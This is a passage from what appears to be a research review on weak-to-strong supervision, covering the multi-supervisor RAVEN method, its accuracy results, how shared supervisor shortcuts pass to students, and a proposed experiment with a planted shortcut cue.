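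Jeon and colleagues recommend using several supervisors. In their method, RAVEN, the student learns first from only the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then from all the examples. In the second stage, training also adjusts each supervisor's weight to reduce the mismatch between the student's predictions and the combined labels. The most accurate supervisor usually got the highest weight, although the process never used true labels. With three supervisors, accuracy was 52.8% on the wildlife photographs, 73.7% on the tissue slides and 29.5% on the satellite images. Each score is higher than the ordinary student's but still far below the score with true labels.

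The method depends on the supervisors making mistakes on different examples. In the main experiments they differed only in their random starting points, which was enough to make their accuracy vary a lot on unfamiliar data. But like the combined supervisors of Xu and colleagues, they would be little help against a shortcut they had all learned. The examples they agreed on would include those the shortcut led them all to mislabel, so the student would start by learning those mistakes.

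None of these shifts isolates a shortcut. A new camera site changes the lighting, the angle and the mix of species as well as the background. The supervisor may have failed because it relied on the background or because it classified unfamiliar pictures poorly in general. If the second cause explains most of its mistakes, a student that shared none of its shortcuts could still have scored just as low.

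### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied student size, the overlap of pretraining data and a consistent supervisor shortcut together. Burns and colleagues varied size over a wide range, but their supervisors' errors arose naturally, and their models came from one family and presumably learned from similar data. Liu and colleagues used supervisors with a known shortcut, but changing the student also changed its architecture and pretraining. None of the language-model experiments used a supervisor with a planted shortcut.

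Researchers could do all three in one experiment. They would pretrain students of several sizes, either on the supervisor's pretraining data or on data that doesn't overlap with it. The supervisor would follow a planted cue at a known rate, and the researchers would train each student on the supervisor's labels and on true labels. They would measure each student's counterfactual sensitivity to the cue before and after this training. If large students ignored the cue only when their pretraining data were separate from the supervisor's, size alone would be poor protection. If they ignored it before training and followed it afterwards, regardless of their pretraining data, the labels would be the problem.
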